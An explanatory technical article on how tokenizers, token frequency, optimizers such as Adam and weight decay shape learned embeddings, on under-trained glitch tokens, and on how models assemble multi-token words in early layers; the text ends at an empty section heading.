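# How token frequency and tokenization shape the internal representation of concepts in language models

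## Tokens, concepts, and what a clean representation is

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. As it learns, it forms internal patterns that track what the text is about, such as a city, a language, an insult or a lie. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such networks, want to find the pattern for a given thing, distinguish it from similar patterns and change it without disturbing the rest. Their success depends partly on how often the training text mentions that thing, which may be millions of times or only a few dozen. It also depends on how a separate program cuts the text into pieces before the model reads it, leaving some words whole and breaking others into three or four fragments.

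The question connecting the two is whether a usable pattern forms only after something has appeared a minimum number of times, or improves gradually with more mentions.

### How a tokenizer gets its vocabulary

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words, single characters or bytes. Its builders fix its vocabulary before the model's training starts. They usually use byte-pair encoding (BPE), a data-compression method from 1994 that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted to text in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015). BPE starts with single characters, counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a corpus, and joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol. It adds that symbol to the vocabulary and counts again. The final vocabulary contains the starting characters plus one entry per merge.

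Sennrich and colleagues give a corpus small enough to work through by hand. It contains "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. A dot marks the end of each word, and no pair spans two words.

| Merge | Pair joined | Occurrences | "newest" afterwards | "low" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | n e w es t · | l o w · |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | n e w est · | l o w · |
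| 3 | est + · | 9 | n e w est· | l o w · |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | n e w est· | lo w · |

Three pairs tie with a count of nine in the first round, and the program merges the first one it encountered. Six more merges yield, in order, low, ne, new, newest·, low· and wi. After ten merges, "newest" and "low" are single tokens, while "lower" still takes four (low, e, r, ·) and "widest" takes three (wi, d, est·). Meaning and grammar play no part in these merges. Swapping the counts of "newest" and "widest" and running ten merges again makes "widest" a single token and leaves "newest" as ne, w and est·.

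Half of the ten new entries no longer occur as tokens in the corpus, because every es was merged into an est, every est into an est·, and lo, ne and new were likewise merged into longer tokens. Sennrich and colleagues found a real example in their training text, where every occurrence of the entry "safeguar" had been merged into "safeguard". A string of letters can therefore be common while the token with that spelling is rare or absent.

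A tokenizer's vocabulary depends on the counts in its own corpus, which may differ from the text the model trains on. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) presents an attack based on this dependence. Each merge joins the most common remaining pair, so the ordered list of merges constrains which kinds of text the corpus contained and in what proportions. Languages that are scarce in the corpus tend to need more tokens per word on average (a quantity researchers call fertility). *Train It and Forget It* (2025) notes that the tokenizer's corpus often correlates with the model's training data, so a word common enough to get its own token is usually also common in that data. Where the two corpora differ, the vocabulary can contain a token that almost never appears in the model's training data.

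### From token to prediction

Inside the model, a token is the number of a row in the embedding table. Each row holds the vector for one vocabulary entry, a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers, and the model begins by looking up that vector. At the end, a second table of the same shape is used to map vectors back to vocabulary entries. *Tokenizers*, an online textbook chapter, calculates that the two tables together require about 820 million parameters for a vocabulary of 100,000 entries at that width, which is one reason not to give every word its own token.

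Between the tables lie the layers. The standard architecture for large language models is the transformer, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it in terms of a running vector at each position in the text, the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds something to it. Its attention step brings in information from the streams of other tokens, and its feed-forward step works on one token's vector by itself. Leaving out some details, for a token t:

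x₀ = E[t]

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + attentionₗ + feedforwardₗ

After the last layer, the output table turns the vector into one score per vocabulary entry, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. For the text "The capital of France is", most of the probability should go to "Paris".

The vector at any point along the way is the model's activation there. In the middle layers, it reflects much more than the token's identity. For example, "bank" in a text about rivers and "bank" in a text about loans start from the same embedding row but have different activations by then. A word like "widest" in the toy corpus has no row of its own, so the layers have to build a representation of it from wi, d and est·.

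### How uneven the exposure is

Word frequencies in almost every language roughly follow Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its frequency rank. In the Brown Corpus, about a million words of American English, "the" occurs 69,971 times and "of" 36,411 times, close to half as often. The third word, "and", occurs 28,852 times, where the law predicts 23,324. The law predicts 70 occurrences at rank 1,000 and 7 at rank 10,000. Berman and Stapleton (2026) point out in *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* that the fit is worst at the two ends. Grammar makes the top few words more frequent than the law predicts, while at the bottom, chance in sampling affects the counts and many words occur exactly once. Rare concepts fall at the bottom, so the law is only a rough guide to their frequency.

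Zipf's law also predicts how much of a text the top k words cover. In a language of V words that obeyed the law exactly, their share would be Hₖ/H_V, where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. With 100,000 words, the top 2,500 would make up about 69% of all text, and the rarer half of the vocabulary less than 6%. In real corpora, the top words' share is a little higher. Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, found that the top 2,500 words cover 74.4% of FineWeb-Edu and 75.5% of OpenWebText, two web corpora for training models.

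Tokenizing text leaves this imbalance in place. Berman and Stapleton started from single characters and found that token frequencies moved closer to Zipf's law as merges accumulated. Kim found that a vocabulary of 24,000 entries already gives over 95% of those 2,500 common words their own token, so a larger vocabulary mostly adds rare entries. In Kim's experiments, going from 24,000 to 196,000 entries lowered the model's average loss slightly, from 3.179 to 3.136 nats (loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer). On the rarest 20,000 words, the loss rose from 11.2 to 13.4, so the probability the model typically gave such a word when it was the right answer fell about ninefold. Training minimizes the average loss, which can fall even as predictions of rare words get worse, because the 2,500 common words make up nearly three quarters of the total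 loss.

### Four frequencies, and two ways to count them

People call a concept frequent or rare in the training data and may mean any of four things by it.

A token's frequency is how often the tokenizer produces it. In the toy corpus, the letters l-o-w occur seven times, but the token low· occurs five times and the token low twice. A word's frequency doesn't depend on how the tokenizer splits it, so "widest" has a frequency of three even though no single token stands for it. A rare word can also consist of familiar parts. *Sonnensystem* (solar system) may be rare in a corpus where *Sonne* and *System* are not. Sennrich and colleagues examined 100 German words from outside the 50,000 most frequent in their data and found 56 compounds, 21 names and 6 loanwords.

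A concept is a property or thing in the world that text can be about, and it can usually be worded in many ways. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reproduce the texts that activate one internal pattern labeled "Byzantine Empire". These include passages on the Eastern Roman Empire, on the Blues and Greens of Constantinople, and on the same empire in French and Spanish. Counting the word "Byzantine" would miss several of them. A word count can also include too much, since "Paris" is also the name of a Trojan prince and several towns in America. For deception, word counts work even less well, because a deceptive text hardly ever contains the word "deception".

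A fact appears even less often than the concepts it relates, because only a passage that states or clearly implies the relation counts as an exposure to the fact. For example, 100,000 documents might mention the Byzantine Empire, while only 200 give the year it lost Syria.

Each of these frequencies can be a count or a rate. The exposure count is how many times the item has appeared in training so far, and the exposure rate is the share of the training data in which it appears. In the idealized language of 100,000 words, the word at rank 50,000 makes up about 1.7 of every million words. It appears once or twice in a million words of training data and about 1.7 million times in a trillion, but its rate is the same. Any claim about a minimum frequency has to specify whether it means a count or a rate. Longer training on the same mixture eventually brings every concept in it up to a minimum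 count, but only a change in the mixture can bring a concept up to a minimum rate.

### Four tests of cleanness

Many interpretability methods assume that a model encodes a concept as a direction in the space of its activations. An activation h is then roughly a weighted sum,

h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

where each w is a direction and each f measures how strongly the matching concept is present in the text. A pattern of this kind is a feature. (Usage varies, and Peng and colleagues keep the word for a single number in a representation.) Concepts belong to the world and features to the model, and whether a feature matches a concept is something to test. "Clean" is shorthand for passing four tests that turn up again and again in the literature.

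The simplest test of a clean representation is whether a probe can read the concept. A researcher collects texts with and without the concept, records the model's activations h, and fits a vector v and a constant b so that v·h + b is positive when the concept is present. If the probe works on new texts, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form, but the model may not use it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), cites probes on an untrained chess-playing network with random weights. The probes still scored 0.89 on whether a player may castle, because that correlates with the move number and the notation. A failed linear probe doesn't prove that the concept is absent either, since some stored information needs a nonlinear readout.

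A readable direction may still lie close to others. Its entanglement is the largest absolute cosine similarity between it and any other feature's direction, from 0 for right angles to 1 for the same line. If all directions have length one, a reading along w₁ returns f₁, the strength of its own feature, plus (w₁·w₂)f₂ and a similar term for every other feature. If w₁·w₂ is 0.5, a second feature with strength 4 adds 2 to the reading. Some overlap is unavoidable when a layer holds more features than it has dimensions, a condition called superposition. Measuring entanglement requires the directions of all the other features, and nobody has the full list for a trained language model.

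Steering tests how a direction w affects the model's output. While the model runs, the researcher replaces h with h + αw, or subtracts the part of h that lies along w. If the representation is clean, the behaviour changes as expected and little else does. Limiting other changes is hard because a push along w₁ also moves the reading along w₂ by α(w₁·w₂). Wu and colleagues (2025), whose benchmark Shi and colleagues review, scored steered text from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for containing the concept. Directions from the simplest method (the average activation with the concept minus the average without it) scored 0.239, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. With every method they tested, the model followed instructions less well as the push grew stronger. A poor steering score could therefore reflect a messy representation or a flawed steering method.

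Probes and steering vectors start from a concept that the researcher has already named. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the activations and proposes directions of its own. It is a small separate network with an encoder, which turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from that list:

z = ReLU(Uh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

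loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of D is one entry in a learned dictionary of directions, and the matching number in z is how strongly that entry fires. The first part of the loss penalizes bad reconstruction, the second penalizes firing, and λ sets the weight of the second relative to the first. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the K largest numbers in z. After training, a person or, more often now, another language model reads the texts on which an entry fires and names the entry. Many entries never fire. In a dictionary of 34 million entries for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, roughly 12 million were alive, meaning that they sometimes fired. A concept passes this test if some alive entry fires when the concept is present and stays quiet otherwise.

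That loss has no term for concepts, though, and the entries depend partly on the random seed. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, stress that the same SAE can recover very different concepts from the same data when started from different seeds. Newer tools work differently. For example, the natural language autoencoders of Bogdan, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) translate an activation into a written description and back.

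A concept can easily pass one of these tests and fail another, and Shi and colleagues collect several cases. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on a model that had learned chess from game transcripts. Probes scored 0.98 at reading properties of the board from the model's activations, while the best SAEs scored 0.48 on coverage, which measures how well single entries pick out the same properties. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) found single neurons that detect French text. Deleting one raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion, which evidently relied on it little. In an artificial setting with known true directions, Bal (2026) found 22 SAE entries that each matched a true direction with a cosine above 0.90, but two of them never activated when their feature was present.

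### What a threshold would look like

If representations form only above a threshold, one of these scores plotted against exposure count should stay at chance at first, then climb steeply over a narrow range. If representations improve gradually, the score should rise from early on, perhaps by a similar amount for each tenfold increase in exposure.

A gradual change can easily be mistaken for a threshold. If the cosine between a model's direction for a concept and the ideal one rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.95 as exposures go from ten to a million, and the researcher calls the concept "represented" once the cosine passes 0.8, the plot will show a jump created by the cut-off. SAE results are especially prone to this problem, because a dictionary either has an entry for a concept or lacks one, whereas probe accuracy and entanglement come in degrees. The threshold may also come from the SAE rather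 than the model, if the model's direction forms early and the SAE gives it an entry only much later. Good evidence for a threshold in the model itself would be a jump that still appears with a graded measure and in more than one of the tests, in training runs that vary count and rate separately.

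## How often a token appears and how well its vector is learned

A token's rows in the embedding table (the input table) and the output table both start out random. How often the token appears during training affects the two rows differently.

### How training changes the two rows

At each training step, the model predicts the next token at every position in a batch of text, which may hold several million tokens. The optimizer then computes the gradient of the average loss, which is how much the loss would change if each number in the model rose slightly, and shifts the numbers so that the loss falls. In plain gradient descent, the shift is the gradient times a step size η, the learning rate.

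A token's input row is used only where the token occurs in the text. If a batch doesn't contain the token, changing that row can't affect the loss, so its gradient is exactly zero.

The output row gets a gradient at every position, because the softmax compares the scores of all tokens. Write h for the final vector at some position, wₖ for the output row of token k and pₖ for the probability the model gives it. One prediction changes the row by

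+η(1 − pₖ)h if k is the right answer

−η pₖ h if another token is the right answer

up to the averaging over the batch. The first change raises the token's score in similar contexts and the second lowers it.

Suppose a model trains on a trillion tokens in 250,000 batches of four million. One token appears a million times and another ten times. The first appears about four times per batch on average, so its input row gets a gradient at almost every step, while the second token's row gets one in only ten of the 250,000 steps.

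On the output side, an untrained model gives each token a probability of about 1 in 100,000. Summing the factors in the formula gives each row a total downward weight of about 40 per batch. The upward weight is about 4 per batch for the common token, while the rare token gets an upward weight of 1 in each of the ten batches that contain it. Both scores therefore fall at first. Under plain gradient descent, the upward and downward pushes balance only when a token's average probability equals its exposure rate, which is one in a million for the common token and one in a hundred billion for the rare one. Other things equal, the common token's score is then 2.3 below its starting value and the rare token's is 13.8 below.

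The downward pushes come from all kinds of text, so early in training they add little information to the row except that the token is unlikely. Only the ten upward pushes carry information about the contexts where the token appears. A rare token's output row can therefore reflect its rarity quite accurately while containing hardly any information about its meaning.

### Weight decay and shared tables

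Most training runs also use weight decay, which multiplies parameters by 1 − ηλ at every step to keep them small. With η = 0.0004 and λ = 0.1, a row with no gradient loses half its length about every 17,000 steps. For the token with ten appearances, decay would erase most of the change one appearance made to the input row before the next appearance.

*The Fair Language Model Paradox* (2024) reports a related effect on predictions in copies of Apple's OpenELM, a 270-million-parameter model, trained on IMDB film reviews with different amounts of weight decay. More decay significantly raised the loss on low-frequency tokens but barely changed the loss on high-frequency tokens. Developers who watch only the average loss could easily miss this.

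Some developers exempt the input table from weight decay. OLMo 2, an open model family, does so to keep training stable. In its one-billion-parameter version, Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026), in *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches*, found that the typical size of an entry in the table grew from 0.020 at the start to 0.068 after 40,000 steps and 0.153 after 300,000. A row that never gets a gradient stays at 0.020, so an unseen token ends up with a short input vector compared with the rest of the table. Its vector would also be short with weight decay, because decay would shrink its row. Decaying the table also raised the loss by 0.04 to 0.06 nats in small networks that Nakatsuka and Kubo trained.

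Other models save memory by tying the tables, so that a single row serves as both input and output. The row of an absent token still receives all the downward pushes. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B, an earlier model of the same family. After they fitted a linear map between the tables, the tied rows had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the untied model's output rows and 0.53 with its input rows. Output gradients dominate the shared table early in training, so a tied row is shaped mainly for prediction and is less suited to being the input to the first layers.

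Lopardo and colleagues also plotted row length against token frequency after 10,000 steps. The untied input rows had barely changed in length since the start. In the untied output table and the tied table, length rose with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences in a sample of English text, then fell. Tying is now used mostly in smaller models. Qwen3, for example, ties the tables in models with up to four billion parameters and separates them in models with eight billion or more.

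### Why Adam learns rare tokens faster

Plain gradient descent trains language models poorly, and Zipf's law seems to be a large part of the reason. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained the smallest GPT-2 design on Wikipedia text and sorted the tokens by frequency into ten groups, each making up about a tenth of the data. Gradient descent made little or no progress on the groups of rare tokens, while Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, improved on all ten groups.

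To check that frequency was responsible, they built the same imbalance into MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They kept the ten digits at about 5,000 images each and added some 10,000 new classes of five images each, made by stamping barcodes on copies of existing images. Both optimizers had solved the original task completely. On the new one, Adam learned both the common and the rare classes, but gradient descent made almost no progress on the half of the data from rare classes. The gap remained when every step used the whole dataset, so rare classes missing from small batches can't explain it.

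Kunstner and colleagues explain why rare tokens are learned slowly with a toy problem in which each token has its own parameter and its own loss, weighted by the token's frequency πₖ. After t steps of size α, the parameter's distance from its best value is (1 − απₖ)ᵗ times the starting distance. Raising α much above 1/π₁ would make training unstable for the most frequent token. If α = 1/π₁ and token frequencies follow Zipf's law, the token at rank k needs about 0.69k steps to halve its distance, or roughly 700 steps at rank 1,000 and 69,000 at rank 100,000.

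Sign descent, a simplified stand-in for Adam, uses only the sign of the gradient, so it moves every parameter by the same amount. A token's low frequency shrinks its gradient but doesn't change the sign, so rare and frequent tokens are learned at the same speed. Kunstner and colleagues prove a version of this for a setting in which each class has its own input axis. Under gradient descent, the loss on class k falls in proportion to 1/(πₖt), where πₖ is the class's frequency and t is training time. Under sign descent, it falls exponentially at a rate that doesn't depend on πₖ. They concede that this setting favours sign descent.

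Their experiments concern the tokens a model predicts, but they suspect that rare input rows have the same problem, and there Adam's advantage is easy to calculate. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, m of the gradient and v of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η m/√v

The full formula also has a small constant that prevents division by zero and a correction for the first steps. With the common settings β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, one appearance of a token after a long absence moves each coordinate of its input row by a total of about 5.8η, however small the gradient was. At OLMo 2's peak learning rate of 0.0004, that is 0.0023. Ten appearances that all pushed the same way would add up to 0.023, about the size of the random numbers the row started with, so even with Adam, the input row of a token seen ten times could be half noise.

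When token frequencies follow Zipf's law, the advantage of sign descent over gradient descent grows with the vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) analyses a very simple language model, a square table that predicts the next token from the current one alone. With d tokens, the number of steps needed to cut the excess error to a fraction ε of its starting value grows as d^(1−ε) for gradient descent and as √d for sign descent. For 100,000 tokens and ε = 0.1, that is about 32,000 steps against 316, ignoring constant factors. Real token counts from OpenWebText, with vocabularies of up to 32,000, matched the predicted growth. But when frequencies fall off faster than under Zipf's law, sign descent scales worse than gradient descent.

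### Adam's bias against rare tokens

Adam starts moving a rare token's output row sooner than gradient descent does, but the row ends up slightly off target. When the token appears, the gradient gives its score one large push upward, and between appearances it gives the score many tiny pushes downward. Gradient descent adds these pushes up. Adam first divides each one by √v, where v is a running average of the squared gradient. √v is largest just after the token appears and shrinks until the next appearance, so the division sharply reduces the upward push and magnifies the later downward ones.

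Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, works out where the score settles. The exact result is for RMSProp, which is Adam without the averaging of the gradient, in a model that ignores context and with a token that appears at regular intervals. The model's probability for the token then settles at

κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1)) times its true frequency, with κ = (1 − β₂)/(qB)

where q is the token's exposure rate and B is the number of tokens in a batch. The factor is 0.77 at κ = 1, 0.22 at κ = 5 and 0.03 at κ = 10. A lower learning rate doesn't help, since it shrinks the upward and downward steps equally. When Kar let the tokens arrive at random, as they do in real text, the shortfall was much worse. Near κ = 5, the model gave such tokens roughly 3% of their true frequency.

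With β₂ = 0.95 and batches of 4,096 tokens, κ exceeds 1 for every token rarer than about 12 in a million. With batches of four million tokens, that threshold falls to about one in 80 million. At the larger batch size, the token that appears a million times in a trillion would be safe (κ ≈ 0.01), but the one that appears ten times would be far too rare for any accurate estimate (κ = 1,250).

κ depends on the rate at which a token appears, not its total count, so training ten times longer on the same mixture would give the rare token a hundred appearances without changing κ. The formula also describes a smooth decline, with no sudden drop at any frequency. It is still unclear how large the effect is in big models, because Kar's experiments with context used a small model and synthetic text with a vocabulary of 2,048.

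Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, argues that the same division by √v also distorts the embeddings by making them cluster in one direction instead of spreading out. Kar shows that adding the same shift to every output row leaves the predictions unchanged if the input and output tables are separate and have no weight decay. The shift does change the cosine similarities between rows, so two rare tokens can look related when they share little else.

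### Tokens the model has hardly met

In the extreme case, a token is in the vocabulary but almost never appears in the training data. Some of these under-trained tokens are left over from merging, like "safeguar" in the corpus of Sennrich and colleagues. Others come from text that was common in the tokenizer's corpus but rare in the model's. *From Where Words Come* (2026) examined three coding models and found that 44% of the under-trained tokens in StarCoder2 were variable names or parts of them. It attributes these to tokenizers overfitting to large code repositories. In the other two models, CodeGemma and Qwen 2.5 Coder, which have larger vocabularies, most under-trained tokens were non-Latin words or characters.

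Tokens created by late merges are especially likely to have poorly learned vectors. *MUTANT* (2025) compared two tokenizers that shared the first 90% of their vocabulary. One filled the last tenth with ordinary merges and the other with multi-word expressions. Models trained with the ordinary merges had far more tokens whose vectors resembled those of tokens that never occurred in training.

These tokens first attracted wide attention in early 2023, when *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) reported a set of strings that made GPT-2 and GPT-3 behave bizarrely. The models sometimes responded to them with insults, and many of the strings made outputs vary when they should have been the same every time. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) explains that the pair were grouping tokens by their embeddings for other work when they noticed odd strings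 that kept turning up near the centres of the groups. The same strings lay closest to the average of all 50,257 embeddings, where one might expect an embedding with little training of its own to end up.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed this into a systematic search. It averages the output rows of entries known never to occur, such as reserved placeholders, then flags other tokens whose rows point in nearly the same direction. In models with separate input and output tables, it can instead flag tokens with short input rows. The last step is to prompt the model to repeat each flagged token, since a token it can't reproduce probably rarely appeared in its training data. Land and Bartolo found that roughly 0.1 to 1% of the vocabulary was under-trained in the models of that time.

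The same kind of search in gpt-oss, the open-weight models OpenAI released in 2025, gives a similar figure. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, found 936 input rows with lengths around 2, far below the rest. These rows make up just under 0.5% of the 201,088-token vocabulary listed in the *gpt-oss* model card. Almost all belong to reserved tokens or to bytes that never occur in valid text.

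Junk strings from Chinese gambling and pornography sites, by contrast, had unusually long rows. When Finke asked the models to translate 50 of these strings, they recognized some but failed on many. Strings with more GitHub search hits got more correct answers (a rank correlation of 0.45). This fits gradual improvement with exposure, although search hits are only a crude proxy for training data. It is unclear why the rows are long, but Adam's oversized updates to rare rows may contribute. In this model, a short row is a sign that a token never occurred, and many tokens that occurred a few times don't have short rows.

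Behavioural tests find far more problem tokens. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, asked ten models to repeat, spell and count the characters of every entry in their vocabularies. Results for some of the 2026 models are below.

| Model | Vocabulary | Can't repeat | Fails at least one of three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 6.8% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 248,320 | 7.0% | 12.5% |
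| GLM-4.7-Flash | 154,880 | 7.9% | 13.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 262,144 | 8.3% | 13.8% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 262,144 | 9.0% | 18.4% |

These figures include failures not caused by under-trained tokens. The two Gemma models have the same vocabulary, but the smaller one fails on a third more entries, so some failures must come from limits in the model's general ability. A model may also represent a token's meaning well and still miscount its letters.

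### Reaching the same concept through other tokens

Tang and colleagues then tried to repair the failures without changing the models. One of their examples is "fortawesome", a name connected with a library of icons. Some tokenizers turn it into a single token, and a model given that token described a game about building forts. When the user typed "fort awesome" with a space, the model correctly described the icon library. The repair method, GlitchPatch, feeds the model a different sequence of tokens that spells the same text. On average, it fixed 85% of the failing tokens.

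That figure depends on a search through up to eight candidate sequences for each token. Undoing the last merge fixed only 38 to 44% in the three models where Tang and colleagues tried it. Repeating and spelling also have little to do with meaning, so questions about entities whose names contain a failing token are a better test for concepts. Across five models, accuracy on these questions rose from 44% to 69% with the new sequences. Where a new sequence corrected the answer, the model had stored the relevant information, but the single token's vector gave poor access to it.

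A poorly trained token vector is weak evidence that the model represents the corresponding concept poorly. A poorly trained vector for "Byzantine" would affect only the passages that use that token, and writers can refer to the empire in many other ways. The model's layers can also combine several familiar tokens to represent a word, so a concept may be well represented even if no single token stands for it.

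## How models build one word out of several tokens

In detokenization, a model's early layers combine the pieces of a split word into a representation of the whole. Roughly, attention carries information from the earlier pieces to the position of the last piece, where feed-forward steps turn it into a vector for the whole word.

### A technical term in four tokens

"Reticulum" is a biological term for a netlike structure, usually the network of membranes inside a cell. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) lists it as four tokens in Llama-2-7b, a 32-layer model from Meta. Suppose the tokens are "ret", "ic", "ul" and "um", and the text is "Proteins fold in the endoplasmic reticulum".

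At the input, the model looks up one vector for each of the four pieces. Each vector reflects all the words in which its piece appears, so the vector for "um" is as closely related to "colosseum" as to cells. Information in such a model flows only from left to right, so the position of "ret" receives nothing from the three later pieces. Of the four positions, only that of "um" can draw on all the pieces.

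Over the next few layers, attention adds information about ret, ic and ul to the residual stream at um. Some of it comes directly, and some through the streams at ic and ul, which have already taken in information about ret. The feed-forward steps at um then add vectors that depend on the combination. After perhaps six or seven layers, the activation at um should resemble what a single token for "reticulum" would have produced.

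Later layers can then add related information at um, such as a link to ribosomes, and the model can retrieve the concept from that position when it processes later words. The streams at ret, ic and ul also continue to the last layer, but they represent only parts of a word unless the context identifies the word before its last token, as "endoplasmic" may well do here.

### Finding the whole word at its last token

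Much of this picture comes from *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024), which ran most of its experiments on the same Llama model. The researchers first tested whether the model's activations distinguish words from nonwords. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens, keeping those that typically end words in last place. A simple classifier, which labels an activation by its four nearest neighbours, performed near chance on the last token in the first few layers and reached 89% accuracy at layer 13. On the second-to-last token, it reached only 61%. Familiar combinations of tokens would have helped at both positions, so the difference suggests that the model registers a complete word.

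In the next experiment, Kaplan and colleagues split words that normally have their own token into two to five pieces, then compared the activation at the last piece with every row of the input table. By layer 15, the original word's row was the closest in more than 80% of cases, and for 93.2% of the words it was the closest in at least one layer. For words split by typos, the latter figure was 66%.

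Words that the tokenizer always splits have no row for comparison, so Kaplan and colleagues took the activation at each word's last piece and inserted it where the word would go in a new prompt, "Repeat this word twice". With activations from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full word 64% of the time, although it had never received such a vector as input. For 77.4% of the words, it succeeded with the activation from at least one layer.

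The failures could be words that appeared too rarely in training for the model to learn to assemble them, as an exposure threshold would predict. Checking this would require counts of how often each word appeared. The model may also represent some of these words well and still fail the test, because it has to take a mid-layer vector as input and then spell the word out.

Kaplan and colleagues tested what the feed-forward steps contribute by splitting words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and looking for feed-forward outputs at "ing" that matched the whole word. Such outputs occurred in about 5% of layers. Deleting them cut the share of recovered words from 85% to 18%, while deleting the same number of random outputs made almost no difference. The model also relied on the assembled word to answer questions. When country names were split in two, it named the capital correctly 88% of the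 time. Random deletions lowered this to 74%, and deleting the outputs that matched the country lowered it to 41%.

### What disappears at the last token, and what the model copies from it

Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the token at a position, and the tokens around it, from the activation at that position. At most positions, the probes stayed fairly accurate through the early layers, but at the last token of a multi-token word or name, accuracy dropped sharply, even for that token itself. After a few layers, for example, a linear probe can no longer recover "Star" or "Wars" from the activation at "Wars" in "Star Wars". Feucht and colleagues call this token erasure and interpret it as a sign that the model is combining the tokens into a representation of the whole word or name.

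They then used erasure to search for the units a model treats as words. For a sequence of n tokens, they measured how much the probes' probability for each correct token fell between layers 1 and 9, and computed

ψ = (sum of drops for tokens inside the sequence − sum of drops for tokens outside it) / (1 + 2n)

where 1 + 2n is the number of drops they measured. On 500 Wikipedia articles, the method found about 1,800 sequences in Llama-2-7b, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or names. But it found fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in the text. In Llama-3-8b, whose vocabulary is four times larger, only 5% of the sequences were multi-token words or names, and many of the rest were longer phrases such as "gold medalists". Erasure is a real pattern on average, but it can't yet provide a list of the words a model knows.

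If the last token holds the whole word, other parts of the model should read the word from that token. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for this in induction heads, the attention components that copy text from earlier in a prompt. They tested which heads raise the probability of a name's second token before the model has produced the first, since such heads probably carry the whole name. These heads, called concept heads, tend to attend to the ends of words. When Llama-2-7b is about to copy "windowpane" (window, p, ane), concept heads attend to "ane", while ordinary induction heads attend to "window", the next token to copy.

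Disabling the token-level heads stopped the model from copying nonsense, but it could still translate words. With 32 of these heads disabled, it paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to copy. Disabling the concept heads made it worse at translations, synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy verbatim. The pattern was similar in Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b and less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues also recorded the outputs of 80 concept heads while the model translated "child" from Spanish to Italian. They inserted these outputs into a prompt asking the model to translate a different word from Japanese to Chinese, and the model wrote the Chinese word for "child". The heads therefore carry something closer to a meaning than to a spelling.

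### Looking words up or computing them

Kaplan and colleagues describe the feed-forward steps as retrieving words from an inner lexicon. Alternatively, the model might compute each word from its parts by a general procedure. A lexicon would need a separate entry for every rare word, and each entry might form only after a threshold number of exposures. A general procedure could work even on words the model has hardly seen.

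Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, examined the process in more detail. They split single-token words and compared the activation at the last piece, two layers from the end of the model, with the activation that the intact word produces. They call the cosine similarity between the two canonicity. In Llama-2-7b, it varies a lot even between words that share a piece:

| Split | Canonicity |
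|---|---|
| po + or | 0.91 |
| err + or | 0.48 |
| fo + lder | 0.94 |
| fo + od | 0.51 |

Busigin and Pinter assembled over 6,000 pairs of each type and copied activations from the successful split into the failed one. In pairs such as "poor" and "error", the last piece is the same, so the difference has to come from the earlier piece. Copying the attention output of the model's second layer closed 53% of the gap, so a model given "err" + "or" moved about halfway to its usual representation of "poor". In pairs such as "folder" and "food", the earlier piece is the same, and copying the attention output closed just 1% of the gap, while copying the same layer's feed-forward output closed 53%. Attention carries the information about "fo", and the feed-forward step combines it with "lder" or "od".

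To test the lexicon idea, they multiplied the second layer's feed-forward output by a number between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at a multiplier of 0 to 0.95 at 1, then declined. They argue that the lack of a sudden jump rules out retrieval of discrete entries. That seems too strong, because halving a vector fetched from a table would also roughly halve its effect. Gradually changing the input to the feed-forward step would be a better test. The evidence for assembly at the last token is solid, but it is still unclear how much of that assembly is lookup.

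Busigin and Pinter found both stages in all twelve models they tested, which came from eight families. Models with rotary position encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between tokens, needed one to five layers to build most of a word's representation from its tokens. Older designs that learn a separate vector for each position needed five to ten.

### What splitting costs

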